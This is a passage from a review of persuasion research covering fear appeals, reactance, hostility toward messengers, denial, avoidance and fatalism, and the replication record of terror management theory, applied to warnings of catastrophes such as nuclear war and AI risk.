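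Smerecnik and Ruiter had only 30 people in each comparison and Smalec and Klingle only 22, and neither negative result can be distinguished from zero. Wong and Cappella had almost 280 people in each comparison, and found effects of 0.81 with high efficacy and −0.01 with low. That sample is large enough to rule out a boomerang of much more than 0.25. So the pattern Peters and colleagues reported also appears in the larger database, at least in experiments that deliberately lowered efficacy.

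The pattern is not universal. Wurtele and Maddux tried to persuade women to exercise, and the frightening message had its largest effect (1.42) when it contained no efficacy information. When the message added only the reassurance that exercise would be easy, the effect was −0.11. With 40 women in each comparison, this may be noise, but it is a reason not to base a rule on a few selected experiments, including the three above.

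The results also differ for two other reasons. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, whereas most of the samples in the larger pool measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change. And in the larger pool, researchers had not randomly assigned messages to contain an efficacy statement, so studies that included one may have differed in other ways, such as topic or quality. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are only correlational. Where the results conflict, the six experiments are better evidence of what happens when people doubt the remedy, because they varied that doubt directly, but their results are less reliable because there are so few of them.

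### Which kind of efficacy information matters

Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate response efficacy from self-efficacy, which earlier researchers had partly combined. They screened 821 papers and kept experiments that compared a fear appeal with a milder message or none, measured intentions or behaviour, and described the message in enough detail to code. About half of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples met these criteria. For each type of efficacy, coders recorded whether the message contained encouraging information, discouraging information or nothing.

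Fear appeals had a larger effect when they included encouraging information about response efficacy, telling people that the remedy works (0.35 with it, 0.18 without). Information about self-efficacy did not increase the effect, which was 0.29 with it and 0.31 without. Messages that combined both kinds of information were not reliably better than messages with neither. This surprised Bigsby and Albarracín, because Rogers's and Witte's theories each call for both. Bigsby and Albarracín advise always telling people that the recommended action works.

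They then looked only at the 19 comparisons in which researchers had varied efficacy information as well as threat. Among people who saw a strong fear appeal, those who also got efficacy information scored 0.79 higher on intentions and behaviour than those who got discouraging information or none. Peters and colleagues, who looked at behaviour alone, found a difference of 0.71. The two camps' estimates of how much efficacy information helps a frightened audience are close, and both are large for this field.

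The finding about self-efficacy is less secure. Two-thirds of the messages contained no information about it, and only Wurtele and Maddux had varied it independently of response efficacy. It may also be hard to raise by assertion, since a sentence telling smokers that quitting is easy will convince few of them. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which covered a wider range of attempts to make people aware of a risk. The effect was 0.98 where the attempt raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy, and 0.38 where it raised only response efficacy. So self-efficacy seems to matter when people actually come to feel it.

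Seventeen comparisons involved fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy, and these still had a positive average effect of 0.23. Fear appeals that told people the action was difficult averaged 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results are odd because, if efficacy works as Witte supposed, a message that frightens people and then tells them the remedy is useless should do worse than no message. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may unintentionally write a more persuasive text for the fear appeal than for the comparison. If they are right, some of the benefit that every meta-analysis attributes to fear comes from better writing.

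### The dispute over behaviour

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and three colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support positive effects of fear appeals, and accused health psychologists of promoting them anyway. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published commentaries on their article. Malouff, in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, reduces the argument to two claims, that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals change health behaviour in people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, frightening smokers is a waste of effort.

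White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies* that laboratory experiments do show changes in behaviour. Much of this dispute is between two research groups. Kok, Peters and Ruiter wrote the 2013 meta-analysis and, with two others, the 2018 critique. Albarracín co-wrote the 2015 and 2022 meta-analyses and the reply.

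The critics are right that few of these studies measure behaviour. Only 17 of the 248 samples in the 2015 pool included all three kinds of outcome, and Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whatever outcomes each sample had into one figure. They justify this by noting that the three measures were closely related in those 17 samples. They also analysed behaviour separately and found that messages changed it when they made a danger look both severe and likely to strike the reader. The confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.24 to 0.63. This is evidence against the claim that fear appeals have no effect on behaviour, though some of the behaviour was self-reported. Behavioural studies have remained scarce since then. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, which included only one, drew 42 of its articles from 2020 to 2024.

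In the larger pool of studies, messages about smoking had an average effect of 0.26 across 40 samples, which is more encouraging about smokers than the critics' two steps would suggest. But some of those samples consisted of nonsmokers, and few of the studies measured whether anyone quit.

Publication bias could also make the average effect look too large, if journals reject experiments in which the frightening message failed. Both Tannenbaum and colleagues and Bigsby and Albarracín looked for signs of this, such as a shortage of small studies with disappointing results, and found little. One of Bigsby and Albarracín's tests suggested that journals favour very strong results, but correcting for it left the average almost unchanged, at 0.24 to 0.25. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, because nine in ten of the articles in the 2015 pool had been published, and the tests are poor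 at detecting missing studies when results vary as widely as these do.

In 194 of 244 samples, researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message, and they waited more than two weeks in only 27. Effects did not obviously fade in those 27. Delayed effects averaged 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for messages that did not, but the groups were so small that the second figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.88.

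Critics also doubt that laboratory results apply to real campaigns. Tannenbaum and colleagues found similar effects in field studies (0.31) and in laboratories (0.25). But researchers still decided who saw the message in the field studies, whereas anyone can turn off a public service advertisement. Tannenbaum and colleagues expect their results to hold for real campaigns but accept that nobody has shown this.

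In road safety, the gap between fear and behaviour is unusually wide. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. Where researchers measured fear, the messages had a very large effect on it, about d = 1.7. Their effect on driving was about d = 0.06, not detectably different from zero. Most of the experiments asked people how they intended to drive, and only some used a simulator. Driving messages also had a small effect in the 2015 meta-analysis, at 0.11. The average for fear appeals in general therefore does not reflect topics where they had no detectable effect on behaviour.

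### From health messages to catastrophe

None of the five meta-analyses was about the end of the world. The closest evidence is a small group of experiments on the environment and society, such as one in 1975 on attitudes to energy use during the energy crisis. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 in 13 samples from such experiments. Bigsby and Albarracín, who counted intentions and behaviour but not attitudes, found 0.06 in 11 comparisons, against 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight. The 0.24 and 0.06 come from different sets of studies and different calculations, so the gap between them may mean little. But we would expect such a gap if frightening messages about shared problems changed people's opinions more than their plans.

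Warnings of nuclear war or human extinction lack several features of the pooled experiments. One is personal risk. The classic health message warns the reader that she in particular may get breast cancer. Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.43 for messages that stressed the reader's own susceptibility. Stressing severity alone had no reliable effect on behaviour. Extinction is as severe as a danger can be, but a warning of it cannot tell readers that they are in more danger than anyone else or that their own habits have put them at risk.

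Many of the pooled messages also asked for something easy that the reader could do alone, such as getting a vaccination, taking a screening test or attending a training session. Fear appeals that asked for a single act had about twice the effect of those that asked for a repeated one (0.43 against 0.21), and political pressure on a government requires repeated action. The remedy also has to look effective, and a letter from one citizen rarely does. The figure of 0.18, for messages that do not claim the remedy works, is therefore a better starting point for warnings of catastrophe than the overall averages of about 0.3. Even 0.18 may be too high, since it comes largely from audiences who already had reason to think the remedy worked.

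The timing or likelihood of health dangers is also better known. A driver faces the risk on the next journey, and though a smoker's cancer may be decades away, doctors can say how many smokers get it and at roughly what age. Nobody can give such figures for a nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by AI, so people have to take the probability on trust, and they cannot learn from what happened to others who ignored the warning.

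The participants in these experiments also differed from the public that hears warnings of catastrophe. Their average age was about 23, and two-thirds were women, who respond somewhat more to fear appeals than men do. The average effect was 0.34 among university students and 0.14 in samples from the general population, where the confidence interval reaches zero. Most messages resembled public service announcements, so Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test whether the source matters. They suspected that a respected institution would persuade better than a company with something to gain. Warnings about nuclear weapons and AI often come from campaigners, politicians and firms whose motives the audience has some reason to question.

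## Reactance and hostility toward the messenger

People sometimes reject a warning, whether or not it frightens them, because they resent the pressure it puts on them. The psychologist Jack Brehm explained this resentment in 1966 with his theory of reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. Warnings of catastrophe are likely to provoke reactance because the proposed remedies, such as a ban, a tax or a pause in research, restrict what people may do.

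### How a threatened freedom leads to hostility

Brehm's explanation starts with a freedom, something people believe they can do now or in the future. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, some freedoms matter much more to people than others. Freedoms include opinions as well as actions. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) lists the freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, and to avoid committing to any position.

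Anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise threatens it, including another person's attempt to persuade. Even a message that people agree with can feel like a threat, because it presses them to adopt a view they would rather have reached on their own.

A threat to a freedom arouses reactance, which is stronger when the freedom is important or when losing it seems to imply losing others. If a government proposes a tax on flights, travellers who see it as the first step towards rationing holidays should resent it more than those who see only a higher fare.

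Reactance motivates people to regain a restricted freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing. When US states raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, college students who suddenly became too young to drink could drink anyway or, if they couldn't get alcohol, watch their friends drink. The forbidden thing may also become more attractive. People can dismiss a message by attacking the competence, honesty or motives of whoever sent it, which is called source derogation. Or they can deny the danger, since a command loses its justification if the danger isn't real.

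People who hear a warning of catastrophe often couldn't do the forbidden thing anyway. Those who resent a call to pause AI development can't defy it by training a large model themselves, but they can easily call the campaigner a fraud or decide that the danger is invented. If Brehm was right, people should mostly resist such warnings in these ways.

Brehm and his colleagues thought reactance would more often weaken persuasion than reverse it, because the message may contain good arguments, the speaker may be an expert, or the audience may not care much about the threatened freedom.

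### Measuring reactance

*Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* recounts that Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly and would have to infer it from its effects. This makes the theory difficult to test, because if the only sign of reactance is that people reject a message, researchers can't also use reactance to explain the rejection.

In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure reactance. They gave people health information that showed either more or less respect for their freedom to choose. Then they measured how angry people were, asked them to list their thoughts, and picked out the negative ones. They concluded that anger and negative thoughts are so closely intertwined that researchers should treat them as two signs of one state, reactance.

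Many researchers now use rating scales based on this idea. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, asked whether the video made people feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavorable, negative or bad. A separate scale measured the threat to freedom by asking whether the message threatened viewers' freedom to choose, or tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them or pressure them.

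Stephen Rains tested Dillard and Shen's proposal in 2013 with a meta-analysis of 20 studies. According to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, the intertwined model, which treats reactance as a mix of anger and negative thoughts, fitted the data better than models that treated it as a single process. This is good evidence that anger and negative thoughts occur together, but not that threatened freedom causes them. Kim, Levine and Allen found that the same model also described people's responses to personal insults and poor arguments. A high reactance score therefore shows that a message annoyed people, but researchers need separate questions about freedom to find out whether a threat to it was the reason.

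*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, reports correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Forceful language was associated with more anger (r = 0.21) and more negative thoughts (r = 0.17) than milder language. People who felt more anger or had more negative thoughts were less persuaded (r = −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts).

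By these figures, forceful language does little harm through reactance. If it affected persuasion only by making people angry, its effect would be about 0.21 × −0.23 = −0.05, equivalent to a d of about −0.1. This rough calculation may overstate the harm, because people who already opposed the advice probably got angrier and were also harder to persuade.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and got broadly similar results. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), the pooled studies showed a consistent but relatively weak link between reactance and failed persuasion. The link was the same whether a study measured anger or negative thoughts. Results varied widely between studies, and there were hints that reactance reduces persuasion more among men than among women.

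### Commands and choices

Most experiments on reactance compare two versions of the same advice, one using controlling language such as "you must" or "you have to", and the other using suggestions such as "you could" or "consider". Haijing Ma's 2021 dissertation, *The Effects of Controlling Language, Fear, and Disgust on Responses to COVID-19*, reviews many of these experiments. In a 2007 study by Claude Miller and colleagues, college students who read controlling messages about exercise showed more reactance and found the source less credible. In a 2003 study by Grandpre and colleagues, people who saw explicit anti-smoking messages rated both the message and its source worse, and said they were more likely to smoke.

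Controlling language sometimes works. Ma cites a study from 2000 in which it improved people's behaviour, and an argument by Shen that public service announcements need it because a command is clear and quick to understand. In *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*, Bernard gave 396 people forceful or milder messages about exercise and nutrition. The forceful messages aroused more reactance but also produced more favourable attitudes, perhaps because readers understood them better or took them more seriously.

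The number of forceful features in a message does not seem to affect reactance much. According to Petrova, Ma and colleagues' meta-analysis counted features such as imperatives, absolute claims, exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader has no choice. Messages with more of these features did not arouse stronger reactance. Many experiments combined several features, so it is not yet clear which ones campaigners should remove.

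Some researchers have tried to undo a message's threat to readers' freedom by adding a sentence that restores choice, for example by telling them that the decision is theirs. In *Antecedents to psychological reactance*, an online experiment with 814 people, offering a choice reduced reactance, especially when the rest of the message strongly threatened people's freedom. Richards, Bessarabova and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing psychological reactance to health promotion messages*, found that text meant to reduce reactance worked equally well before and after the advice.

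A change that reduces reactance to a message can also make the message less persuasive for another reason. *Responses to position-disconfirming meta-advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans who were for or against advising others to get vaccinated saw advice that contradicted their position, either alone or paired with advice that supported it. The pairing reduced reactance, which made people more receptive to the opposing advice. But it also weakened their impression that other people approved of that advice, which made them less receptive.

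Assuring people that they have a choice is harder when the remedy is collective. A doctor can truthfully tell patients that vaccination is up to them, but a campaigner for a ban can't tell people that they will be free to ignore it. The campaigner could still say that readers are free to disagree, or that an elected parliament will decide. These weaker assurances may not reduce reactance as much, because the freedoms they protect are different from the one the ban would remove.

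Explaining the reason for a restriction may be more useful. In *Don't touch that dial*, about 500 people responded to changes that a smart thermostat made to its settings. When they were given a reason for the change, they had fewer negative thoughts (by about 0.4 standard deviations) and were less angry (by about 0.3). The evidence that they felt less threat to their freedom was weaker. This suggests that knowing what a restriction is for can make people resent it less, even if they still notice it.

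### The frightening description and the demand

A warning of catastrophe usually contains both a frightening description and a demand, and people who reject it may be reacting to either. Ma's dissertation varied the two independently. In March 2021, 447 Americans read messages urging them to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Some read that they had "only one alternative", and others that they had the option of choosing to be vaccinated. The frightening versions stressed deadly outcomes and used pictures such as a body with a COVID-19 tag or people in protective gear carrying a coffin. The milder versions described less serious symptoms. Ma also varied how disgusting the messages were. Readers answered on scales from 1 to 7.

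| Response | Controlling instead of suggestive wording | Frightening instead of milder description |
|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to freedom | +0.98 | about +0.4 |
| Anger and negative thoughts | No detectable change | Higher |
| Credibility of the source | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Attitude to the message | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Controlling wording made people feel much less free, but the frightening description damaged the speaker's credibility more than the controlling wording did. This is surprising because, in a pilot study, the difference between controlling and milder wording was much more obvious to readers than the difference between the frightening and milder descriptions.

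Reactance theory explains only part of the loss in credibility. In Ma's statistical model, about 0.04 of the 0.29-point drop followed the path Brehm described, in which a threat to freedom provokes reactance, which leads people to disparage the source. Another 0.09 came through anger and negative thoughts unrelated to any felt threat to freedom. About half of the drop, 0.14, did not pass through fear, threat to freedom or reactance, though that figure is uncertain. Fear seems to have helped the speaker slightly, since people who felt more of it found the source more credible and were more willing to get vaccinated.

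So frightening content may reduce a speaker's credibility mainly among people it fails to frighten. Readers frightened by a coffin may think the warning is justified, but others may wonder why the coffin is there. Ma did not test this, and the relationship between fear and credibility is only a correlation.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether frightening descriptions provoke reactance. Ma cites a study by Quick and colleagues of messages about hearing loss. People who felt more fear had more favourable attitudes to the message, but they also felt a greater threat to their freedom, which led them to downplay the message. The experiment with 814 people found more reactance when messages stressed the losses from ignoring the advice than when they stressed the gains from following it. But *Message effects on psychological reactance* pooled 12 such comparisons and found no reliable difference,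 so merely describing a loss doesn't seem to provoke much reactance.

None of the changes in Ma's experiment detectably affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. By March 2021 many readers had probably made up their minds, and their general attitude to vaccines predicted their answers far better than the version they read. An experiment of this size could also easily miss an effect as small as d = −0.1.

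The distinction between description and demand leads to opposite advice on how to respond to hostility. Witte treats reactance as a kind of fear control, which implies that campaigners should say more about the remedy. But if people object to the remedy itself, saying more about it could make them angrier. Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018), in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, note that little research has examined how people's defensive reactions relate to one another. If reactance and avoidance have different causes, the same response may not work for both.

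Commands such as "you must get vaccinated" are an imperfect stand-in for a proposed law, because readers can disobey a leaflet but a ban removes the option. But a law may restrict somebody else. A pause in training the largest AI models would directly restrict a few companies, and most readers would lose only products they might have used later. Restrictions on cars affect people every day. *When Visual Communication Backfires* cites a Swiss survey in which 81% of people would pay more for local and seasonal products but only 40% would give up their car. If Brehm was right, a call to pause AI should provoke less reactance than a call to give up driving, unless people see it as the start of wider controls on technology or oppose government regulation in general.

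The meta-analyses can't answer this question. Petrova reports that Ma and colleagues included only studies on personal health and left out those on actions that benefit others, such as organ donation. Their averages therefore describe how people respond to advice about their own habits, not to a proposal that everyone accept a restriction for the common good.

Studies of campaigns with a shared benefit are closer to warnings of catastrophe. In *Persuasive messages, social norms, and reactance*, Dillard, Tian and colleagues surveyed 681 people during a university's campaign to get students to wear masks, and found that the campaign itself provoked resistance. Masks protect others as well as the wearer, and this was a real campaign rather than a laboratory message. But the researchers didn't randomly assign students to see it, so other events on campus could have affected the answers. In two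 2025 experiments on environmental appeals in Switzerland, political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by any version of the message. This suggests that some people object to a cause before they read the campaign's wording.

A better test would give each person one of four warnings about the same catastrophe, with either a mild or a frightening description and with or without a proposed ban. It would separately measure whether they disliked the description, the ban or the speaker. If the frightening description lowered trust in the speaker even without a ban, a threat to freedom would be an unlikely explanation.

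### Suspected manipulation

People can also become hostile because they think the speaker is deceiving them. Fransen and colleagues treat concern about deception as a motive for resisting persuasion, separate from threats to freedom and reluctance to change. A newspaper reader who isn't asked to do anything about an asteroid has lost no freedom, but may still suspect the paper of exaggerating to sell copies.

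Fransen and colleagues write that people can contest a message by disputing its content, attacking its source or objecting to its methods of persuasion. They propose that concern about deception is the main motive for all three, while threats to freedom may also lead people simply to avoid the message. If they are right, attacks on a speaker are more often a sign of suspicion than of reactance. But they present the framework as preliminary and did not test it.

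According to the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research, people form beliefs from experience about how persuaders work, such as that advertisers use puppies to appeal to the emotions. Once people notice a tactic, they interpret the message differently. They may then see a picture of a ruined city in a leaflet about nuclear war less as information about the war than as a sign of what the campaigner wants them to feel.

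Attacking the source is also easier than answering the argument. Fransen and colleagues cite research by Peter Wright, who regarded source derogation as a low-effort alternative to counterargument because it depends on a single cue. Judging a claim that AI could escape human control requires some knowledge of AI, but anyone can ask whether the person making it runs an AI company. We should therefore expect more attacks on motives when a danger is technical and the audience can't check the evidence.

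Some suspicion of the messenger is reasonable. A charity that raises money by warning of nuclear war benefits when people are afraid, and a reader who discounts its claims for that reason isn't necessarily being defensive. Researchers who count every accusation of manipulation as fear control or reactance therefore mistake some accurate judgements of the speaker for psychological defences. Better evidence would come from experiments that vary whether the speaker has something to gain and measure whether accusations change.

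Existing studies rarely separate suspicion from reactance. One of the four questions on the usual scale for threat to freedom, which Ma also used, asks whether the message tried to manipulate the reader. People who only think the speaker is exaggerating can therefore score as if they felt their freedom was threatened. Suspicion and reactance also have different remedies. Telling readers that the choice is theirs might calm someone who feels bullied but does nothing for someone who thinks the figures are inflated. That person would presumably need evidence from a source with no stake in the matter, or an admission of what the speaker doesn't know.

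Evidence that fear itself makes people feel manipulated is limited. Ma cites a 2015 study by Shen and Coles, in which people whose fear peaked higher felt more manipulated and disparaged the message more. But in Ma's own experiment, people who felt more fear trusted the source more. Viewers found Fehrenbach's two videos about meat equally manipulative, but both were frightening, so the comparison doesn't show whether a calmer video would have seemed less manipulative.

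### Lasting distrust of a speaker

Most of this evidence comes from ratings people gave within minutes of reading a message. Ma's participants took about 18 minutes to complete the whole study, including the questionnaires. A lower credibility score at that point shows that they disliked what they had just read, but they may have forgotten the speaker by the next day.

A credibility rating also partly reflects the person who gives it. Psychologists measure trait reactance, a general tendency to resist influence, by asking people how strongly they agree, for example, that advice makes them do the opposite. In Ma's experiment, people who scored higher on this scale found the source less credible. Some of the distrust a survey records would therefore apply to any speaker.

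Richards and colleagues are among the few who followed people for longer. They found that reducing reactance still affected attitudes and intentions one week later, but they did not report a lasting effect on trust in the speaker.

Hostility may also carry over from one situation to another. In an experiment reported in *The reactive spiral* (2024), people first did a writing task designed to arouse reactance and then faced an unrelated threat to a different freedom. The task affected their response to the threat, which the researchers call preliminary support for carryover. If the finding holds up, people who are still angry about pandemic rules might be hostile to a climate campaigner who had no part in those rules.

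Fransen and colleagues mention the argument that people who catch one persuader in a trick may come to distrust others too, for example by concluding that all advertising is untruthful. If so, one exaggerated warning of catastrophe could reduce trust in other people who warn of the same danger, including those who were careful. A survey can't establish this effect by asking people how much they trust campaigners and how many warnings they have heard, because people who distrust campaigners may also notice and remember more of the warnings that annoyed them.

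To test whether hostility toward a speaker carries over to later warnings, researchers would have to bring the same speaker back weeks later with a warning about something else. They could compare the original audience's response with that of people who had never heard the speaker, and with the original audience's response to a new speaker who gave the same warning. The second comparison would show whether people distrusted one person or everyone who issues such warnings.

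## Denial, avoidance and fatalism

Many people who do nothing after a warning are not angry. Suppose three people read an article arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. One decides that the danger is exaggerated, which is denial. Another stops after a paragraph and thinks about something else, which is avoidance. The third agrees with the article but concludes that nobody can prevent the catastrophe, which is fatalism.

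People who deny a danger, avoid thinking about it or believe nothing can be done about it may look alike because they all do nothing, and researchers have often grouped such reactions together. Tannenbaum and colleagues, for example, count both ignoring a frightening message and disparaging it as "defensive avoidance". But the three groups need different things, since more evidence of the danger might persuade deniers but would never reach avoiders and could make fatalists more hopeless.

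### Telling the three responses apart

Denial can start with doubt about the evidence or with dislike of the remedy. Gerber, Anaki and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of death priming on climate change denial*, asked 219 American Democrats and Republicans to rate 16 statements from 1 to 6, including one that global warming "is natural and does not depend on human influence". Republicans averaged 3.70 and Democrats 2.89. The researchers cite a common explanation, that climate policies conflict with conservative ideas about free markets and personal freedom. If so, a remedy that conflicts less with those ideas should reduce denial even without new evidence about the climate.

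A high score on such a scale doesn't prove that someone is defensive. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, so a person who calls that danger exaggerated may have reached that view by weighing the arguments. Researchers could test for defensiveness by giving two groups the same evidence but different remedies. If the group given the more burdensome remedy believes in the danger less, the remedy is affecting its judgement of the facts.

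A milder defence is to accept that the danger exists but think it more likely to strike other people. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a study by Blondé and Girandola in which a very frightening message increased this optimism but still turned people against the risky behaviour. This defence does not work against an extinction warning, because extinction would kill everyone. Readers who want to feel safer have to reject the prediction, place it far in the future or trust somebody else to prevent it.

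People avoid a subject when thinking about it is unpleasant and seems useless. Avoidance is the hardest of the three to measure, because people who avoid a subject may also avoid studies about it. In the Red Cross experiment on chronic diseases, the researchers could question only people who had finished the course. Of the 377 people who started, 299 answered every question. The researchers then removed 45 who had spent less than five seconds on pages with text or videos. This is a sensible way to exclude careless participants, but it may also exclude people who were avoiding the subject.

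A better way to measure avoidance would be to offer people one article about the threat and one about something else, and record which they open and how long they spend reading it. Giving some people a mild headline and others a frightening one would show whether they avoid the article out of fear or lack of interest. Campaigners might reduce avoidance by giving people an immediate use for the information, such as deciding how to vote the following week.

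Fatalism depends on two beliefs, so one question about hopelessness can't measure it. Researchers could ask people how likely the catastrophe is now, and how likely it would be if millions of people demanded action. Someone who answers 30% and 10% thinks action would help, while someone who answers 30% and 29% is a fatalist. Someone who answers 70% and 40% is more pessimistic than either but has a good reason to act. Fatalism about the climate and the belief that advanced AI is inevitable both keep the two numbers close together. To widen the gap, campaigners need evidence that public pressure has reduced a similar danger before. A more vivid description of the catastrophe would probably raise both numbers and leave the gap unchanged.

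### Terror management theory

Terror management theory suggests that warnings of death may provoke denial because they are about death. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, who proposed the theory in 1986, argued that people know they will die and control the resulting terror through faith in a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs and values. According to *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?*, people may hope to survive death literally, in an afterlife, or symbolically, through their children, their achievements or the groups they belong to. A reminder of death, which psychologists call mortality salience, should therefore strengthen people's faith in their worldview.

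The theory predicts that people who are consciously thinking about death will take practical steps to make it seem less imminent, but that after a few minutes of distraction they will defend their worldview or self-esteem instead. Gerber and colleagues cite a sunbathing experiment in which people planned to use more sun lotion right after being reminded of death, but less after a delay. According to the theory, they planned to use less because a tan made them feel better about themselves.

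If this is right, extinction warnings could backfire. Readers frightened by an article about AI would put it down and become more attached to what they already believed. A believer in technological progress would trust the AI companies more, for example, and a nationalist would be keener to beat rival countries to the technology. Extinction would also destroy the culture and descendants through which people hope to live on, so a warning of it might make people more defensive than a warning about smoking would.

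But the theory also implies that the defence can work in the warning's favour, because a reader whose worldview centres on peace or on protecting future generations should become more committed to those values. Which values people defend may also depend on the norm they have in mind at the time. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* pooled 64 results on this idea and found a combined effect of g = 0.34 (g is almost the same as d), though the estimates were smaller after correcting for selective publication. *Enough Terror to Belong* reports that British people with moderate to high death anxiety during the pandemic later identified more with their country and with all of humanity. This is only a correlation, but identifying with humanity ought to make people more receptive to an extinction warning.

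### Fear appeals that mention death

*A terror management perspective on the persuasiveness of fear appeals* (2005) reports two experiments on drinking and driving. People for whom drinking was an important part of their worldview rejected the message when it threatened death, but not when it threatened arrest or serious injury. They reported the same level of fear each time, so fear alone can't explain the difference. Hunt and Shehryar (2011), in *Integrating Terror Management Theory Into Fear Appeal Research*, argue that researchers have focused on how much fear a message arouses and neglected what it makes people afraid of.

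*Fear and Death* (2013), a meta-analysis of 80 studies, compared terror management theory with Witte's extended parallel process model. It found mixed support for Witte's model. Efficacy was associated with more persuasion when a message was very frightening, as Witte predicts, but messages that aroused more fear were not more persuasive. The type of threat also mattered, which the researchers took as support for terror management theory. Among frightening messages high in efficacy, those that threatened death explicitly were more persuasive than those that only implied it. Implicit messages were associated with a boomerang effect when efficacy was low.

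The researchers concluded that terror management theory explains fear appeals better. The boomerang came from messages that hinted at death and offered little hope of preventing it, so the results don't suggest that campaigners should avoid the word "extinction". A vague, ominous warning about AI with no remedy would be closer to those messages than a plain statement that AI could kill everyone. But this was a conference presentation, and its abstract gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large the boomerang was.

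The larger meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which 89 of the 248 studies mentioned death, is less favourable to the theory. If the theory is right, mentioning death should help when the recommended behaviour boosts people's self-esteem, hurt when they have to give up something that supports their self-esteem, and help more after a delay. The data supported none of these predictions, although some of the comparisons included few studies.

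### The replication record

Psychologists have begun to doubt that reminders of death strengthen people's worldviews at all. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt by 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants, to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. In that experiment, Americans who reflected on their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. About half the laboratories designed their own version from the published description, and the rest followed a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped develop.

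Neither group of laboratories reproduced the effect. Lakens (2022) gives the main estimate as g = 0.07 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), from 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories. He argues that any real effect would be too small to matter.

Defenders of the theory pointed out that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski also argued that the project had broken its own plan, which in their reading required at least 40 people per group. When they kept only the laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports the related argument that the project risked missing a real effect.

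Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, tested how much these choices mattered by analysing 45 versions of the data, each with a different defensible rule for which people and laboratories to include. In 43 of them, the evidence was against the effect. The other two favoured it only slightly, by odds of 1.5 and 1.7 to 1. The versions that Chatard and colleagues preferred included between 225 and 699 people, too few to settle the question. With 2,211 people included, the evidence favoured no effect over a positive effect by about 10 to 1. The critics had a fair point about the plan, but their smaller samples don't provide good evidence for the effect.

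Most other recent attempts have had similar results. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two experiments on patriotism, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked students in 22 laboratories to write about their own death or dental pain, and then to complete words such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffin". Those who had written about death produced, on average, about 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six. The effect was strongest immediately after the writing task, whereas many supporters of the theory expect it to emerge after a delay. Rife and colleagues did not test whether people defended their worldviews.

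Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), reviewed between 643 and 825 studies of mortality salience, depending on the analysis. They concluded that some studies probably reflect real effects but many individual findings may be spurious. They advise researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.37. With about 28 people in each group, the average study would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. Studies this small should often fail to find an effect, so the shortage of failures suggests that researchers or journals left some out.

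Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's reanalysis of the same data, goes further and finds that the evidence doesn't rule out every significant result being a false positive. It also identifies 15 results too strong for chance or selective reporting to explain, though errors or fraud could.

The study closest to a warning of catastrophe is Gerber and colleagues' experiment on climate denial. Half the participants answered questions about their fear of death and the others about their fear of pain. Among those who rated the climate statements immediately, the death questions reduced denial from 3.69 to 3.37. Among Republicans who first spent five minutes on a word puzzle, the death questions seemed to increase denial from 3.41 to 4.01, as terror management theory predicts. But this result came from 49 people and was significant only after the researchers adjusted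 for how politically active people were. When they tested directly whether the combined effect of the questions and the delay differed between the parties, they found no reliable difference (p = 0.36).

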